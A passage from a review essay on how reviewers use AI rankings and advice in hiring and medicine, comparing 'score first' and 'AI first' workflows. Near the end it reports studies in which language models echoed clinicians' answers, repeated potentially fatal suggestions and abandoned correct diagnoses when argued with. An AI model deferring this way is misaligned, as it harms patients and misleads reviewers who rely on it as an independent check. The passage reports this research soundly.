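Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they didn't click on significantly more information. The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on time. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted how confident recruiters were, the group with the 75% AI did better by about 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

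The table also shows that recruiters often overruled a good AI when it was right. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, 11 points less than if they had always followed it. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, but they still overruled it often enough to get 15% of their decisions wrong. Some may well have fallen asleep at the wheel, as the paper's title puts it, but overruling a good AI lowered these two groups' accuracy more. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes want a lower-quality AI to keep people engaged. These results suggest that employers would do better to find out why recruiters overruled a good AI so often.

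The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua assumed this to simplify the mathematics, but it matters for the advice to employers. Recruiters working without AI were wrong on 28% of applications, so extra effort could not have protected recruiters from an AI's mistakes as well as it does in the model.

### Starting at the top of the list

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment saw one application at a time. A ranked list lets reviewers choose whose details to open, and in *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) recorded those choices. They gave 93 participants, most of them psychology students, a mock AI dashboard with ten applicants for a job. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, then did the same for a second job. The first page listed all ten applicants with the AI's ratings and a few keywords. Other pages showed each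 applicant's education, abilities and personality, and a conversation with a chatbot.

Kupfer and colleagues planted three errors in each list. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, studied the order in which participants clicked through such a dashboard. The number and ages of the participants, the tasks and the planted errors all match those in the other paper, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and should not count as independent tests.

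Malin and colleagues recorded which applicant each participant looked at most. The applicant at the top of the list got the most attention 36 times in the first task and 20 times in the second. If participants had spread their attention evenly, each applicant would have got the most attention about nine times. Applicants ranked eighth to tenth got less attention than those at the top.

This evidence is about attention and doesn't show that position alone changes who gets an interview. The applicant at the top also had the AI's highest rating, and people may open the first file only because they start there. To isolate the effect of position, an experiment would have to show reviewers the same applicants with the same ratings in different orders and compare how often they chose each one. Even so, omission errors are probably more likely at the bottom of the list because reviewers pay less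 attention to it.

In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no files and chose five people from the first page alone. All 31 contained at least one mistake. Thirteen participants opened no files in either task. Among the rest, those who spread their page views evenly across applicants chose better than those who kept returning to a few favourites. This seems to be partly because they looked at more pages overall.

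Kupfer and colleagues also found that participants who spent more time on applicants' own pages, and opened more of them, chose more suitable applicants, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5. But a careful participant might both open more pages and judge them better, so the correlations do not show that making people check more would improve their choices. The warnings in the same experiment are a better test of that.

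### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three sets of instructions. A control group of 28 read only how the dashboard worked. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read that data protection law obliged them to verify the AI's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

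The warning about errors led to somewhat more checking. In the first task, participants who read it opened 15 of the more detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot conversations, compared with 15. Most other measures also suggested more checking, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

The extra checking did not clearly produce better choices. In the first task, the warned group chose an average of 4.4 suitable applicants out of 5, and the control group chose 4.1. In the second, the warned group averaged 4.4 and the control group 4.5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The tasks may have been too easy for a warning to help, since both groups averaged more than four suitable choices out of five. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a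 modest benefit. Malin and colleagues did find a significant link between the warning and the quality of selections, but they left out the 31 selections made without opening a file. The warning may have affected who opened files in the first place, so Kupfer and colleagues' comparison of the full groups is more reliable.

The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, at 4.3 compared with 3.7 on a five-point scale. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. The higher rating therefore partly reflects their checking and may not be a sign of overconfidence.

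The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking or on choices, although participants who read it reported feeling more responsible (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the control group). Mosier, Skitka and Heers had also tried to make pilots accountable, without success. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little. A recruiter working alone through a long list might react more strongly, or might stop noticing the reminder after the first week.

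Gaudeul and colleagues also warned the professionals with the discriminatory AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The AI still moved their choices toward men. No group used the same AI without the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning weakened the AI's influence. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A general warning that some of the 200 scores may be wrong doesn't provide that guidance, because a recruiter still doesn't know which files to open.

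### Taking a bias test first

Some employers use an implicit association test in training on unconscious bias. In Wilson and colleagues' version, which takes about five minutes, people pressed keys to sort faces or surnames and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" into categories as quickly as they could. If someone is faster when White faces share a key with high-status words than when Black faces do, the test records an association between being White and having high status. Participants took the test before screening résumés in half of the conditions and afterwards in the other half.

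Those who took the test first chose more candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13% for high-paid jobs, and preference for Asian candidates fell by about 13% for low-paid jobs. The University of Washington, where most of the research team worked, described this as a 13% drop in bias.

That description overstates the result. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind it was. The pattern also concerned which candidates people chose, averaged over rounds with and without AI. Wilson and colleagues did not establish that the test made people less likely to follow the AI, because the evidence that the test's effect depended on the AI's recommendations fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

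A recruiter who chooses against stereotypes doesn't necessarily resist the AI. If an AI unfairly favours Black candidates for a management job, a recruiter who has just taken the test and leans toward Black candidates for such jobs will agree with the AI more often. The test might offset AI bias that follows the usual stereotypes, but it doesn't help recruiters when an AI misreads qualifications. Participants' test scores also didn't predict their decisions, so if taking the test first does help, a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work just as well.

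### Explaining the AI's advice

An explanation could help with misread qualifications, because it shows the reviewer what the AI relied on. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, as part of five experiments with 1,403 participants. Each participant judged whether 16 applicants were suitable to be head of quality management at a car company. Half the applicants met all the criteria. Most participants received advice on each applicant, and a control group received none. The advice was right for 12 of the 16 applicants.

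The first two experiments tested advice without explanations. In one, 242 HR employees had 45 seconds for each résumé. Those without advice were right 68% of the time. With correct advice, accuracy rose to 71%, and with incorrect advice it fell to 56%. Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a colleague made little difference. The 370 students in the other experiment responded in much the same way.

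People with incorrect advice were therefore wrong 44% of the time, about 12 points more than the 32% for people without advice, so not all of their mistakes were over-reliance. Incorrect advice misled roughly 18% of the people who would otherwise have been right, while correct advice corrected only about 10% of those who would otherwise have been wrong. These estimates come from group averages and assume that nobody moved away from the advice.

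Correct advice was three times as common as incorrect advice, but a piece of incorrect advice lowered accuracy much more than a piece of correct advice raised it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the HR employees did no better with advice than without it. On these figures, the advice would have had to be right about 79% of the time for them to break even. Anyone who had copied the advice every time would have scored 75%, well above what the employees managed with or without it. They lost accuracy both by following incorrect advice and by overruling correct advice, so a remedy that only weakened the advice's influence would address only the first of these errors.

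Cecil and colleagues then added explanations in three further experiments. In the first, 328 students had 60 seconds for each résumé, and some saw a heatmap that coloured each word more darkly the more it had counted in the AI's assessment. Accuracy was 73.7% with plain advice and 74.4% with the heatmap. Some students said they had felt rushed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit. Accuracy was then 72.8% with plain advice and 73.6% with the heatmap.

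The heatmaps may have been hard to read, so a final experiment with 320 students used simple bars. Each bar showed how well the applicant met one criterion, in green if fully met and in red if not. The contradiction should have been obvious when the AI rejected an applicant whose bars were all green. Accuracy was 72.6% without the bars and 74.3% with them. None of the three differences between explained and unexplained advice was statistically significant, and the explanations did not reliably help people recognise incorrect advice.

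A likely reason is that reviewers still have to check the explanation against the résumé. If the AI has wrongly credited an applicant with a qualification, the green bar beside it looks the same as a correct one. The bars may even have made incorrect advice more comfortable to accept. Compared with students who received no advice, those who received incorrect advice with bars were more confident in their decisions, while those who received it without bars were less confident. That lower confidence might have prompted students without bars to look at the résumé again.

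## Scoring candidates before the ranking is shown

Scoring first hides the AI's output until the reviewer has committed to a score, whereas warnings and explanations leave it visible while the reviewer judges. Only one hiring experiment appears to have directly compared scoring before seeing the AI's ranking with scoring after seeing it, and the ranking in that experiment was never wrong. Much of the case for scoring first therefore comes from experiments on trivia questions, photographs and the calories in food.

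### What happens at each step

For the recruiter with 200 applications, the score-first order might work like this:

1. The recruiter opens an application and sees no AI score and no scores from colleagues. The software presents the files in random order, because a queue sorted by the model gives the ranking away even when the numbers are invisible.
2. The recruiter records a score on the rubric, a sentence or two of evidence for it, and a level of confidence.
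3. The software locks this record. The recruiter can add a second score later but can't overwrite the first.
4. The software reveals the AI's score, preferably with the passages in the application that support it.
5. The recruiter records a final score, which may be the same as the first. If the recruiter's first score and the AI's score were far apart, the recruiter also writes down a reason for the final one.

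Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, describe a detailed version for accountants. The accountant records an estimate, the main evidence and a confidence level from 0 to 100% while the software hides the panel with the language model's output. The panel then shows the model's conclusion, a source for each claim and a list of missing information. The accountant rates their agreement with the model from 1 to 7, notes any evidence that only they or only the model used, and explains where their reasoning differs from the model's. The final record contains all of this and a signed conclusion, and a checking program rejects any record with the steps out of order. Huang and colleagues have not tested the procedure on people. The study they propose would have every participant make an independent estimate, so it couldn't show whether that step helps.

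An employer also has to decide whether to reveal the AI's scores after each application or after a whole batch. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants saw the AI's prediction after each case and then had to pick out the features it had highlighted, which showed that they had read its explanation. A recruiter who works case by case has seen nine AI scores by the tenth application and has a fair idea of how high the AI's scores tend to be, so their own first score on that application is no longer fully independent. Locking the recruiter's scores for the whole batch before revealing any of the AI's avoids this problem, but the recruiter may have forgotten the third application by the time its AI score appears. The written evidence from step 2 helps with that.

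The rule about written reasons can also bias the final scores. If recruiters have to justify changing their first score but not keeping it, they will probably keep it more often because that is less work, even when the AI is right. If they have to justify only keeping it, copying the AI is less work. Asking for a reason after any large disagreement, whatever the recruiter decides, avoids both problems. Huang and colleagues take this approach by having accountants explain which advice they accepted and which they rejected. They also warn that people may fill in such forms as a ritual.

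### Delayed output and output on request

Some workflows resemble the score-first order but don't require the recruiter to lock in a score before seeing the AI's. An employer could make the AI's score appear 30 seconds after the recruiter opens a file, but the recruiter might spend that time just waiting instead of reading. An employer could also put the AI's score behind a button. A recruiter who wants to save effort can press it at once, while one who is confidently wrong may never press it and never learn that the AI disagreed. Buçinca and colleagues tested versions of the score-first order, the delay, and the button outside hiring.

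A delay or a button also leaves an employer without the first score it needs to measure the AI's influence. For that reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had workers make a first choice about each image they were sorting before they saw an AI's recommendation.

### Why the order should matter

Scoring an application before seeing the AI's ranking makes the recruiter's first score independent, but it doesn't guarantee a better final score. Suppose a recruiter would score an application 60 on their own, the AI scores it 80, and the recruiter gives the AI's score a weight of 0.4. The final score is 68 whether or not the recruiter wrote down the 60 beforehand. Scoring first changes the final score only if it changes the recruiter's own score or the weight they give the AI's.

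Scoring candidates before seeing the ranking could change both how recruiters read a file and how much weight they give the AI's ranking. A recruiter who has to enter a score and some evidence has to open the file, and reads it without a number that might draw attention to facts that fit. The effect on weight is harder to predict. A recruiter with an independent opinion can check the AI's ranking against it, but may also be reluctant to give that opinion up.

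In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who saw another person's advice before making their own judgement with people who saw it afterwards. In one study, 605 participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and half guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise. Participants were told the advice was another person's guess, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible. Those who saw it first trusted it less and gave fewer answers close to it, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. In another of the five studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

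A larger experiment with 1,232 participants included bad advice, such as telling people that a 40-year-old was 20 or 60. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who saw bad advice before guessing anchored on it and became less accurate. People who saw good advice first also lost accuracy because they adjusted away from it. Those who guessed first did better in both cases, although getting advice in either order was better than getting none.

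This suggests that scoring first could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. But people who guessed first tended to ignore advice far from their own guess. That is sensible when the advice is absurd, as it was for some of these participants, but a recruiter who has badly misread a file might ignore a correct AI score for the same reason.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that having one's own opinion can make final judgments less accurate. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group gave their own estimates, saw five other people's, and then gave final answers. They kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. The other group saw six people's estimates without knowing which food they referred to, and their answers were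 off by 66 on average. Averaging the six estimates would have reduced the error to 55.

In a follow-up with 89 students, those who knew the food saw the other estimates immediately and wrote down only a final answer. They were again off by 76 calories. Comparing groups from separate experiments is a rough method, but the result suggests that knowing the food was enough to make people discount the advice, whether or not they had first written down an estimate. A recruiter who reads an application with the ranking in view also forms an opinion, so showing the ranking first may not avoid this problem.

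### An anchor before or after the facts

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested how order affects anchoring. They recruited 312 people online and excluded 23 who failed attention checks, leaving 289. Each participant made eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi or the top speed of a penguin. Before each estimate, one group saw an anchor and then read background information, while the other group read the information first. Within each group, some people saw anchors that were clearly too high and others saw anchors that were clearly too low.

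The measure was

|estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

If the true value is 60 and the anchor is 80, an estimate of 70 gives 10/20, or 0.5. An estimate equal to the anchor gives 0, and a correct estimate gives 1. Lower values mean stronger anchoring, the reverse of Jacowitz and Kahneman's index. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background information and 0.68 when it came after, so the late anchor influenced estimates less.

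Wu and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but the two means and their standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) imply about 0.79, and the test statistic implies about 0.76. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong. Their theory, which they derived from the way language models process text, predicted an effect between 0.35 and 0.55. They count 0.52 as confirmation, but 0.76 or 0.79 would be well outside that range. The discrepancy matters less for the comparison of the two orders, because the direction of the effect is the same in all of these figures.

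A bigger limitation here is that nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the anchor. People in the late-anchor group were like a recruiter who reads the file, sees the AI's score and only then decides on a score. The experiment is therefore evidence for delaying the AI's output until the recruiter has read the file, but it did not test what people do with a locked score once they see a different one. The late anchor may still have pulled people's estimates, since 0.68 is below 1. But there was no group without an anchor, so some of that shortfall could be due to people not knowing much about penguins.

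The anchors were also deliberately misleading, so reducing their influence was bound to help, but reviewers may not benefit from being less influenced by a good AI score.

In another study by Wu and colleagues, 175 people made estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The order made more difference for those remembering the longer number. If this carries over to hiring, order would matter most for recruiters with a lot on their minds. Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure had no effect on anchoring, which is a reason for caution, although time pressure is different from distraction.

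### The one direct test in hiring

Langer and colleagues compared the orders in a laboratory experiment on hiring. The 122 participants were German, and 71% were students, mostly of psychology or business. They played hiring managers at a telecommunications company that needed sales managers. In each of five rounds, they could listen to recordings of about a minute from six applicants, and then hired one applicant.

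One group saw no ranking. Another saw the system's A, B and C grades before listening to any applicants. The third group chose an applicant first, then saw the same grades and could change their choice. This group recorded only which applicant they preferred, with no scores, rubric or written reasons, so their procedure was simpler than the five steps above. The experimenters did not tell any participants how reliable the system was.

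| | No ranking | Ranking first | Choice first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 42 | 36 | 44 |
| Chose an A applicant, round 1 | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Chose an A applicant, rounds 1–3 | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Chose an A applicant, round 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| Chose an A applicant, round 5 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Average seconds per round | 347 | 346 | 363 |
| Satisfaction with the decision (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
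| Rise in confidence in own hiring ability (1–7 scale) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their choices. In the first round, people who saw a ranking, whether before or after choosing, did somewhat better than people who saw none, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The choice-first group took about 17 seconds (5%) longer per round than the ranking-first group, which was not a significant difference either.

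The ranking-first group didn't finish sooner than the others, apparently because its members still listened to the applicants, at least at first. By the last round, all three groups were taking about four and a half minutes, although six recordings of about a minute each would take around six minutes to play in full. Participants in every group had probably started to skip parts of the recordings, so having to choose first evidently didn't make people listen to every applicant in full.

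The groups differed most clearly in how participants felt. The choice-first group was more satisfied with its decisions than the other two groups and gained more confidence in its ability to select staff. Langer and colleagues suggest that participants treated the ranking as feedback. The ranking matched 84% of their first choices, so it usually confirmed them. The groups reported similar levels of responsibility for their decisions.

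These results can't show whether scoring first improves decisions, because the ranking was always right. Langer and colleagues wrote the applicants' texts to be strong, middling or weak, confirmed with 25 other people that readers could tell the difference, and graded the applicants to match. Nobody could make a mistake by following the ranking, so the experiment had no over-reliance to reduce. The task was also too easy for either order to help from the fourth round on, when almost everyone chose an A applicant, including all 42 people without a ranking.

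The experiment contains a hint of under-reliance on the ranking. Averaged over the five rounds, 89% of the choice-first group's final choices were A applicants. The ranking agreed with 84% of the group's first choices. If those applicants all had an A, people gave up only about a third of the choices that disagreed with the ranking, even though the ranking was right every time. Their reluctance was reasonable, since they didn't know how good the system was. The ranking-first group did no better, averaging 88%.

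A worse system might undermine the gain in confidence. A recruiter who chooses well and then sees a wrong ranking gets false feedback, and may lose confidence or learn to look for the wrong things. Langer and colleagues expect that an unreliable system could confuse people and make them reconsider good decisions.

### When the AI's list comes first

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) could be read as support for showing the AI's output early. It covers 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment platform where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, each search has opened with a slate of 100 candidates recommended by an AI. Recruiters can look through the slate or skip it, and then search by hand. They view about 106 CVs per job and contact about 23 people. The search results hide names, photographs and gender.

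Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contact 0.8% of the women and 1% of the men, the ratio is 0.8. To calculate the ratio for the AI alone, Kaya and Bogers counted all its top picks as contacted.

| How the candidates were found | Women's chance relative to men's |
| --- | --- |
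| AI's top picks | 0.699 |
| Manual search, slate skipped | 0.813 |
| Chosen from the slate by recruiters | 0.791 |
| Manual search after checking the slate | 0.876 |
| Slate and later manual search combined | 0.854 |

Recruiters produced the most balanced lists when they looked at the AI's picks and then searched for themselves, even though the AI's picks were the least balanced. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the two steps works better than either alone, but they could not show how looking at the picks changed the later searches.

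The slate may not have changed how recruiters searched. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check it, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The ratio counts every available CV, including those of people in other occupations. At Jobindex, 81% of electricians' CVs belong to men, so a search for electricians gives a low ratio even if the recruiter treats male and female electricians alike. If recruiters skipped the slate more often for jobs like this, their manual searches would look less balanced for that reason alone. The jobs do seem to have differed, since the AI's top picks, which recruiters did not influence, were slightly more balanced on jobs where recruiters checked the slate (0.710) than across all jobs (0.699).

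Gender balance is also a different outcome from accuracy. Jobindex doesn't know which of the contacted candidates got the job, so the study can't show whether recruiters who checked the slate found better people.

Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't carry over to a ranked pile of applications. A Jobindex recruiter can't read 180,000 CVs and, without a recommended slate, would see only the people their search terms bring up. The slate adds people those terms might have missed, and the recruiter can still search for anyone it leaves out. A poor recommendation wastes a few seconds. A recruiter with 200 applications already has everyone in the pile, so a ranking can't add anyone and only affects who gets attention.

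A slate can narrow a search too, for instance if the recruiter looks for more people like a few of those on it. Whether it does depends on what the recruiter does next, and at Jobindex recruiters usually ran a fresh search. An employer could therefore have the AI suggest people at the search stage, and later have recruiters score all the candidates without seeing the AI's scores or knowing which candidates it had suggested.

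### The experiment still missing

No published hiring experiment appears to have varied whether reviewers score candidates before or after seeing a ranking that is sometimes wrong. Cecil and colleagues gave people incorrect advice, but always before the decision. *Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments on AI interviews with real applicants. In one, the researchers randomly varied whether recruiters saw a report on the interview. In the other, they varied whether applicants took the AI interview before any recruiter looked at them. Neither experiment had recruiters record a judgement and then see the report.

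*Better Together* suggests the scale at which scoring first is practical. In its first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, and recruiters could evaluate each application in detail. In the second, the recruiter had thousands of applicants, and the researchers considered a shortcut unavoidable. A rule that recruiters must score everyone first would be hard to follow there.

The missing experiment would not be complicated. Researchers would give the same applications to two randomly chosen groups of recruiters, one in each order, with an AI that was wrong about a known share of them. They would then compare the accuracy of the final decisions separately for the applications on which the AI was right and those on which it was wrong. If q is the share on which it is right, scoring first improves accuracy overall when

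(1 − q) × gain where the AI is wrong > q × loss where the AI is right

If an AI is right about 80% of applications, and scoring first makes recruiters 12 percentage points more accurate on the ones it gets wrong, overall accuracy improves only if they lose less than 3 points on the rest. Langer and colleagues' experiment could measure only the loss, because its ranking was never wrong. Outside hiring, Fogliato and colleagues have used an AI that made mistakes to compare showing its output before and after people make their own judgments.

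## Tests in medicine, risk prediction and forensic science

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the score-first and ranking-first orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each dog had. The AI, which Mars was considering introducing, gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag next to those at 60% or above.

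Eleven radiologists worked in the ranking-first order, with the AI's output beside the X-ray. The other eight worked in the score-first order. They first answered for all 33 findings, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could change their answers. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had previously labelled each image, and Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it.

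| | Ranking first | Score first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Jump at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Correct answers, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct where the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |

The 91% and 89% in the first row look close because most findings were absent in most dogs, and both the AI and the radiologists usually left them unmarked. Only 7% of findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of these findings as present, compared with 65% in the score-first group (p = 0.07).

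The flag threshold offers another way to measure the AI's influence. A finding at 61% confidence is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59%, but only the first has a red flag. If radiologists mark the first much more often, the flag is probably the reason. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the chance of marking a finding jumped by 0.24 at the threshold in the ranking-first order and by 0.11 in the score-first order. The score-first radiologists settled nearly all their answers before seeing any flags, so the flags can't explain most of the 0.11. Findings just above and just below the threshold probably differed in some other way, which would have affected both groups. The effect of the flags is therefore probably closer to 0.13 than to 0.24.

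After seeing the AI's output, the score-first radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements. They had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand and changed about 5% of those, perhaps because reopening a finished case takes effort. Their results are therefore close to what they would have achieved without AI. By contrast, the pathology specialists studied by Rosbach and colleagues moved almost halfway to the AI's estimate after a two-week gap.

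The last two rows of the table show how this independence affected accuracy, but only on findings where radiologists usually agree, because the right answer is most reliable there. Scoring first made the radiologists 4 percentage points more accurate where the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate where it was right. At those rates, scoring first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. These estimates are rough. The two figures for findings where the AI was wrong have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the 4-point gain could be chance.

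When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%). When it flagged a less urgent finding, the ranking-first group marked it 76% of the time and the score-first group 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but it suggests that the radiologists checked more carefully when a mistake could be dangerous.

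The two orders took about the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a comparison of groups of eight and eleven could easily miss a moderate difference. The score-first radiologists still felt that the AI slowed them down. They gave it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36%. The gap in usefulness grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five images to about 30 points for the last five, so their opinion of the AI did not improve with practice.

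Seeing the AI's output first had another possible advantage. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the ranking-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the score-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on a few people. Still, an employer that uses the score-first order shouldn't assume that recruiters will seek help when they disagree with the AI. A rule could send large disagreements to a second reviewer whether or not the recruiter asks for one.

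The ranking-first radiologists also agreed more with one another (0.55) than the score-first group did (0.49), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from everyone looking at the same flags. Likewise, if two recruiters have both seen the AI's ranking, their agreement is weaker evidence about the candidate than agreement between two recruiters who haven't.

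### Doctors who did revise their answers

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, also compared the two orders, but its doctors made much more use of a second opinion from an AI. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and suggested up to three next steps. Other doctors marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions written for this task.

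One group gave the AI the case and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI produced its own analysis and a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one. The doctors then revised or kept their answers.

| | AI first | Own answer first | No AI |
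| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 27 | 43 | The same 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Average seconds per case | 631 | 688 | – |

The 75% is the average for the second group's first answers, before they consulted the AI. Both groups did significantly better than that with the AI's help. The difference between them was 3 percentage points, which was not significant (confidence interval about −2 to 8). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so either order could still have a smaller advantage.

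The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's treatment. The difference was statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 1 to 16 points, and it was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

In the answer-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues did not sort the cases by whether the AI was right, so these counts don't give the helpful and harmful switching rates. But the doctors clearly didn't stick to their first answers as the radiologists did. They received a written criticism of each diagnosis and had to respond to it, whereas the radiologists received 33 confidence levels they could ignore. The doctors had also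 volunteered for a study of AI, and 91% of the participants said beforehand they were open to using it for complex cases. In both groups, at least 95% said afterwards they would use the tool in their daily work.

The AI was very good at these cases. Everett and colleagues report that it scored 90% alone in the abstract, but 87% in the results. They also mention a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably compares the AI's median with the doctors' averages. On either figure, the AI scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, though not significantly better. With an AI this accurate, an order that brings people closer to its answers will usually look better, and the trial offers little evidence about how order would matter with a less accurate AI.

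Doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors in this group did not follow the instructions on every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raises the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and makes it statistically significant. But it also makes the groups less comparable, because it removes doctors from only one group.

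### When the AI repeats the reviewer's answer

When doctors pasted in their own answers, these seemed to influence the AI's supposedly independent analysis, a problem that most discussions of anchoring overlook. The instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed that it did not seem to be doing so. Everett and colleagues then checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when its input contained them, compared with 3% when its input contained only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

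Suppose a recruiter scores an application 60, notes that the applicant seems weak on project management, and pastes both into a chat assistant along with the CV. The assistant replies with a score of 62 and the same criticism. The recruiter now appears to have confirmation from a second judge, but the assistant might have given 80 from the CV alone. In that case, averaging 60 and 62 would barely reduce the recruiter's error, and a rule that flags large gaps between the scores wouldn't catch it.

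The copying also makes the trial's comparison harder to interpret. The two groups saw the AI's analysis at different times, but its quality also differed, because the AI could repeat the mistakes of doctors who answered first. The 8.9-point difference may therefore have little to do with doctors being reluctant to revise their answers. A fair test of the order would have the AI analyse the case in both groups without seeing the doctor's answers.

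*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the copying directly, using 61 published cases and 21 versions and settings of eight language models. They ran each case without a doctor's opinion, with an expert opinion that included the correct diagnosis, and with a misleading one that left it out. With the expert opinion, the share of runs in which the AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's rose from 66% to 94%. The correct diagnosis appeared about 20 percentage points more often, partly because the AI was repeating an answer it had just received.

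With the misleading opinion, the correct diagnosis appeared 5 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, in at least one of 20 runs. Because the models differed so much, an employer would need to test the one it uses.

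Arguing with the AI doesn't reliably reveal whether the reviewer or the AI is right. After models chose the correct diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues gave them arguments for a plausible but wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that did more reasoning switched only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted an argument for the correct diagnosis about 27% of the time.

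Adding a statement that the doctor was unsure made the models less vulnerable to misleading opinions. For models that readily conform to the doctor's view, Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the AI's answer before entering the doctor's reasoning. An employer can follow this advice and still have recruiters score first, if the AI scores each application in the background from the application alone. Conventional rankings already work this way, since the model ranks the applications before a recruiter opens them. The main risk is with chat assistants, because the recruiter decides what to paste in and may include their own opinion.

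### An AI that was wrong a quarter of the time

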